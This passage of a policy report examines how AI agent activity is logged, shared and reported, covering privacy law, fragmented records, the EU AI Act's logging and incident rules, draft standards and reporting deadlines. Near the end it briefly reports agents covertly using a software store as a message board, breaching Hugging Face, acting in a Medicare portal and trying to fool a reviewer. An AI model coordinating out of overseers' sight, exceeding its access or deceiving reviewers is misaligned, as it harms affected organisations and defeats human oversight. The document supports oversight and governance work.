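Srikumar and Nguyen prefer to set the level of monitoring by risk, but an agent's risk can change after a company assigns it a tier. For example, a vendor's update might let an agent that summarises meeting notes email its summaries, which means it can now send confidential figures to the wrong person. Workshop participants complained about how quickly vendors' products change. A company that uses tiers should therefore reassess each agent once a year and whenever the agent gets a new tool.

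### Privacy law and customer contracts

A useful log of the purchasing agent contains staff names, delivery addresses and anything a customer typed. European privacy law allows a company to keep personal data only as long as it needs it for a stated purpose, so the possibility of a future investigation doesn't justify keeping everything forever.

Sharing logs is harder than keeping them. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, according to work that Rao and colleagues cite, and the company's promises to business customers may also prevent it from sharing them. If the software firm has promised its shops that no outsider will see their orders, it can't give the supplier a trace, even when both want to find the fault.

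Redaction is a partial remedy. The software replaces the shop manager's name with "person 17" throughout the log and keeps the list of real names in a separate, locked file. This has three weaknesses:

- The rest of the record may still identify the person. If only one manager was on duty at 9:00, the time of the approval is as good as a name.
- Redaction software looks for names, numbers and addresses, and can miss sensitive content that contains none of them. Rao and colleagues cite a study of chatbot conversations in which such detectors mostly missed it.
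- Redaction can remove the evidence. If an agent sends 20 cases to a branch that closed last year and the log masks all addresses, the order looks perfectly normal.

The company could avoid the last problem by masking customers' addresses but not those of its own branches, if someone thinks of this before the failure. Srikumar and Nguyen similarly want privacy protections in the log format from the start, including rules on who may read an entry and how long it is kept.

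Some tools publish only summaries. Anthropic's Clio, for instance, finds patterns across many conversations without showing individual ones. A summary could show that the number of unusually large orders doubled in a week, which might be an early sign of a shared cause, but nobody could use it to trace a particular order.

### Records in several hands

Even if everyone involved in the olive oil order keeps good logs, each company has only part of the story.

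| Company | What it can usually record | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text sent to the model, the reply, and reasoning it may not show customers | Whether the order went out, and what happened next |
| Software firm | The agent's instructions, tool calls and approvals | The shop's real stock, and the model's hidden reasoning |
| Retailer | Stock, deliveries and complaints | The agent's instructions and the catalogue text it received |
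| Supplier | The order it received and its own steps afterwards | What the shop needed, and who approved the order |

The retailer suffers from the mistake first and knows the least about its cause. The model provider could find out whether the same model misread "case of 12" at other software firms, but nobody has told it that the order was wrong. Rao and colleagues cite a similar complaint from transparency research, that model developers don't learn how people use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and reports it.

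Some agents have no provider in this chain. Anyone can download a model with public weights and run it on a private computer, and the model's developer then receives no logs. Employees also use personal accounts for work, so their employer may not know an agent was involved.

Distributed systems add a timing problem. Because messages take time to arrive, a monitor that polls every agent collects statuses from slightly different moments. It might combine the payment agent's status from 9:04:59, before that agent sent a payment, with the supplier's from 9:05:01, after the payment arrived. The combined record would then show the payment as received but not sent. Linked traces reduce this confusion by showing that the payment agent sent the money before the supplier received it.

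Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format that lists the model called, the tools used and the data accessed. Companies could then combine their records easily, as OpenTelemetry's conventions already allow to some extent. But a shared format gives companies no reason to hand their records over. A contract can require them to, for example by obliging the software firm to keep full traces for a year and release those for a disputed order within an hour. A supermarket chain could probably negotiate such a clause, but a single shop will usually have to accept the firm's standard terms. If the software firm is the model provider's customer, neither the chain nor the shop has a contract with the provider.

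### Why a company might prefer a worse log

Good records can cost a company money after a failure. Suppose two software firms sell similar agents, and their contracts make them liable for large orders the agents place without approval. The first firm logs approvals, and its entry for one such order is "none requested", so it pays the $23,040. The second doesn't log approvals, so an auditor can't tell from its log whether the order broke the rule. Unless the contract penalises missing records, the second firm is better off.

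Customers don't necessarily demand better records. One workshop participant said that companies need customers who ask for monitoring, because otherwise nobody will pay for the extra feature. A buyer can quickly compare two agents' prices and speed, but sees the quality of their logs only after a failure. Rao and colleagues also quote participants who blamed a culture of moving fast, even in fields where mistakes have serious consequences.

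A contract or law can reverse the incentive by treating a missing record as evidence against the company that should have kept it. The second firm would then lose the dispute as well. But companies may learn to produce records that satisfy an inspector and help nobody else. Workshop participants brought up Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people are pressured to meet it. For example, if the rule requires an entry in the approval field, a firm could have its software write "approved automatically" on every order.

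Companies also have little reason to report failures to one another, and participants were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Several public databases collect AI incidents, but each uses its own criteria, and participants felt that news coverage largely determines which incidents are included.

### Too few people to read the alerts

An alert is useful only if someone with the right knowledge has time to review it. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71% of those in security operations centres report burnout. That is one figure from another field, but reviewers for AI agents may be harder to find. A person reviewing an alert about a bank's agent, for example, might have to decide whether the agent's choice was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of lending as well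 as skill at sorting alerts.

Two-stage checking still leaves 28 alerts a day. If each were a refused loan that needed half an hour of review, they would take 14 hours, nearly a full working day for two people.

Training more reviewers helps, but slowly, and organisations need more of them as the number of agents grows. Rao and colleagues also quote a participant who warned that an organisation without enough AI experts would have blind spots and too much confidence in its monitoring. Such an organisation might not realise it needs more reviewers, because it would see few alerts and assume all was well.

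Companies can use customers as an extra source of warnings, but participants expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. That bias matters less for finding failures than for market research. The shop that receives 2,880 bottles will complain, but too late to stop the delivery.

### The logs that the EU AI Act requires

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The logging duties cover an agent that scores a bank's loan applicants, but not the olive oil order, because a grocer's purchasing agent isn't on the list. Under the Act, the company that develops and sells the system is the provider, and the bank that uses it is the deployer.

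The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The records must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Their logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article lists no fields for the loan agent. It also doesn't explicitly require records to be linked across companies or protected from tampering. A provider has to work out which events are relevant, and two providers could reach very different answers.

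*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a demanding reading of Article 12. The paper contends that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. For example, a log might show that a bank employee approved the agent's refusal of a loan, but not whether the employee opened the applicant's file. This is a good argument about what an investigator needs, but it's less certain that a court would find the requirement in Article 12, which leaves much open.

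Two more articles require automatic logs to be kept for at least six months. Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* applies to deployers. Providers and deployers must keep the logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can override both duties.

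The phrase about control leaves a gap when the records are split between companies. If the bank's agent runs on another company's model, the full text of each exchange may exist only on that company's servers. That company might be neither the provider nor the deployer of the high-risk system, and then neither article clearly obliges it to keep those logs. The bank can close the gap by recording the exchanges itself or by negotiating for copies.

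The six-month minimum for keeping logs is long enough for most complaints but not for every failure. Eight months passed between the breach by an early Anthropic model in January 2026 and its disclosure. A company that deleted its logs after six months would have had no logs of the breach left by then. Storage is cheap enough for many systems to keep logs for a year or two, but privacy law may not allow it.

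None of these high-risk logging duties apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the article now takes effect on 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The European Commission had proposed delaying the rules by up to 16 months so that they would apply only once companies had standards and other support to help them comply. This reason is fair, since Article 12 gives providers so little detail, but the delay leaves more time for agents to spread while companies keep whatever logs they like.

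### The logging standards

Two unfinished standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that builds on it. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard provides the technical content and the European one connects it to the AI Act. A company that follows a harmonised European standard, one that the EU has formally accepted for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the law.

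In June 2026, the international standard was at its final draft and the European one was open for comments from national standards bodies. The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has separate parts on choosing events to log, storing and protecting logs, and helping deployers monitor a system. It may change without notice. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gave 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European edition of the international standard. Publication then would leave companies less than six months before the first logging duties begin, and standards are often late.

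The drafts go well beyond Article 12. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, reports that the international draft requires logging during routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. The draft's list of what to log includes error codes, severity, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and escalation to a person.

That list suits software that fails with an error message. The olive oil order produced no error message, so a provider that logged little beyond the listed error details would miss the catalogue text and the stock figure. The draft's requirement to log routine activity could cover both, depending on which events the provider chooses to log.

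The draft also sets no fixed format, although an annex contains a sample structure. This makes the standard easier to adopt in a car, a hospital and a bank, but two companies can both follow it and still have records that must be converted before anyone can combine them.

### How soon companies must report

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The harm can be indirect, as when an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment.

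California and New York have their own laws for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law, covers important organisations in sectors such as energy and transport, whether or not AI is involved.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline | Clock starts when |
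|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious incident that harms people's collective interests across several EU countries | 2 days | The provider or deployer becomes aware |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A death | 10 days | The provider or deployer becomes aware |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Other serious incidents | 15 days | The provider or deployer becomes aware |
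| NIS2 | A significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | The organisation becomes aware |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers it |
| RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that it happened, or has good reason to believe so |

The AI Act's deadlines are upper limits. A provider must report immediately once it establishes that its system caused, or probably caused, the incident, and it can send an incomplete report first. Deployers must inform the provider "immediately", which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the draft lets the deployer treat it as unreachable and take over its reporting duties.

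The draft also narrows what companies have to report. Property damage counts as serious only if the owner can no longer use the property as intended and the loss exceeds 5% of its purchase price. 2,880 bottles of olive oil wouldn't qualify if the oil were still usable, however much they cost to return. If an operator of critical infrastructure already reports under NIS2, the cybersecurity law, the draft applies Article 73 only to breaches of fundamental rights. NIS2 would then set the fastest deadline for reporting a power grid failure.

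Article 73 also bars a provider from altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it informs the authorities first. The draft lists software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files among the alterations to consider. This is another reason for a company, even one in a hurry, to pause an agent with its memory intact before repairing it.

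SB 53 covers only serious incidents. These include the theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, if someone dies or is injured, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so probably only that last category could apply. Lawyers could dispute whether agents that tried to fool an imaginary reviewer were deceiving OpenAI.

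### Deadlines in days and failures in minutes

The draft guidance lists an "early warning system" as the first aim of Article 73. Reporting gives early warning to other companies and the authorities, but not to the people already involved in the failure. Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, while the shortest deadline in the table is 24 hours.

The reporting period also starts only when someone becomes aware of the incident, so a company that takes eight months to notice a failure can still report it on time. Once the report arrives, the market surveillance authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. For an ordinary serious incident, those measures can come as late as 22 days after detection.

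Reports can still prevent harm when a failure recurs. If a change to a widely used model makes loan agents reject applicants from certain districts, a report from the first bank to notice could warn the others weeks before they would have found the problem themselves. Reports can also prevent harm when an agent keeps attacking new targets. OpenAI told the Australian government about its agent's activity in the Medicare portal 10 to 40 days after learning of it. A law with a 72-hour deadline would have required an earlier report if it had covered the event, but a 15-day deadline might have made no difference.

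But most of these duties begin only after harm has occurred. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, distinguishes an AI incident, which caused harm, from an AI hazard, which could have caused harm. Article 73 doesn't require anyone to report hazards. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff saw agents using a software store as a message board. Two weeks later, agents breached Hugging Face. Under a 72-hour reporting rule for hazards, an official could have received a report by 30 June, 11 days before the breach. A rule like Article 73 would not have applied, even if it had covered research models, because nobody had been harmed yet.

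A duty to report hazards might lead companies to send thousands of reports about harmless oddities, leaving officials with the same flood of alerts that a company's reviewers face. The Commission's draft gives this reason for limiting reports to serious incidents. A narrower duty might work better, such as one to report any case in which an agent gained access it wasn't supposed to have, even if it did no damage.

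Some of the AI Act's duties apply while a system is running. Deployers must monitor high-risk systems and suspend one if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee and interrupt the system. These duties are much closer to what stopping a cascade requires, but none sets a time limit in seconds or minutes, as the EU's trading rules do for alerts, so a bank that reviewed its loan agent's alerts every Friday could claim to be monitoring it.

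A single time limit for catching failures in all AI systems would make little sense, because a payment can become irreversible in minutes while a refused loan can often wait a few days. Lawmakers could instead require each deployer to state how long its agents' actions stay reversible and to show in a test that it can detect and stop a planted error within that time. Incident reports could also include four times: when the failure began, when the first sign appeared in a log, when a person noticed, and when the system stopped. Companies would need good enough traces to report these times, and regulators could then compare detection delays across more than a few well-known cases.
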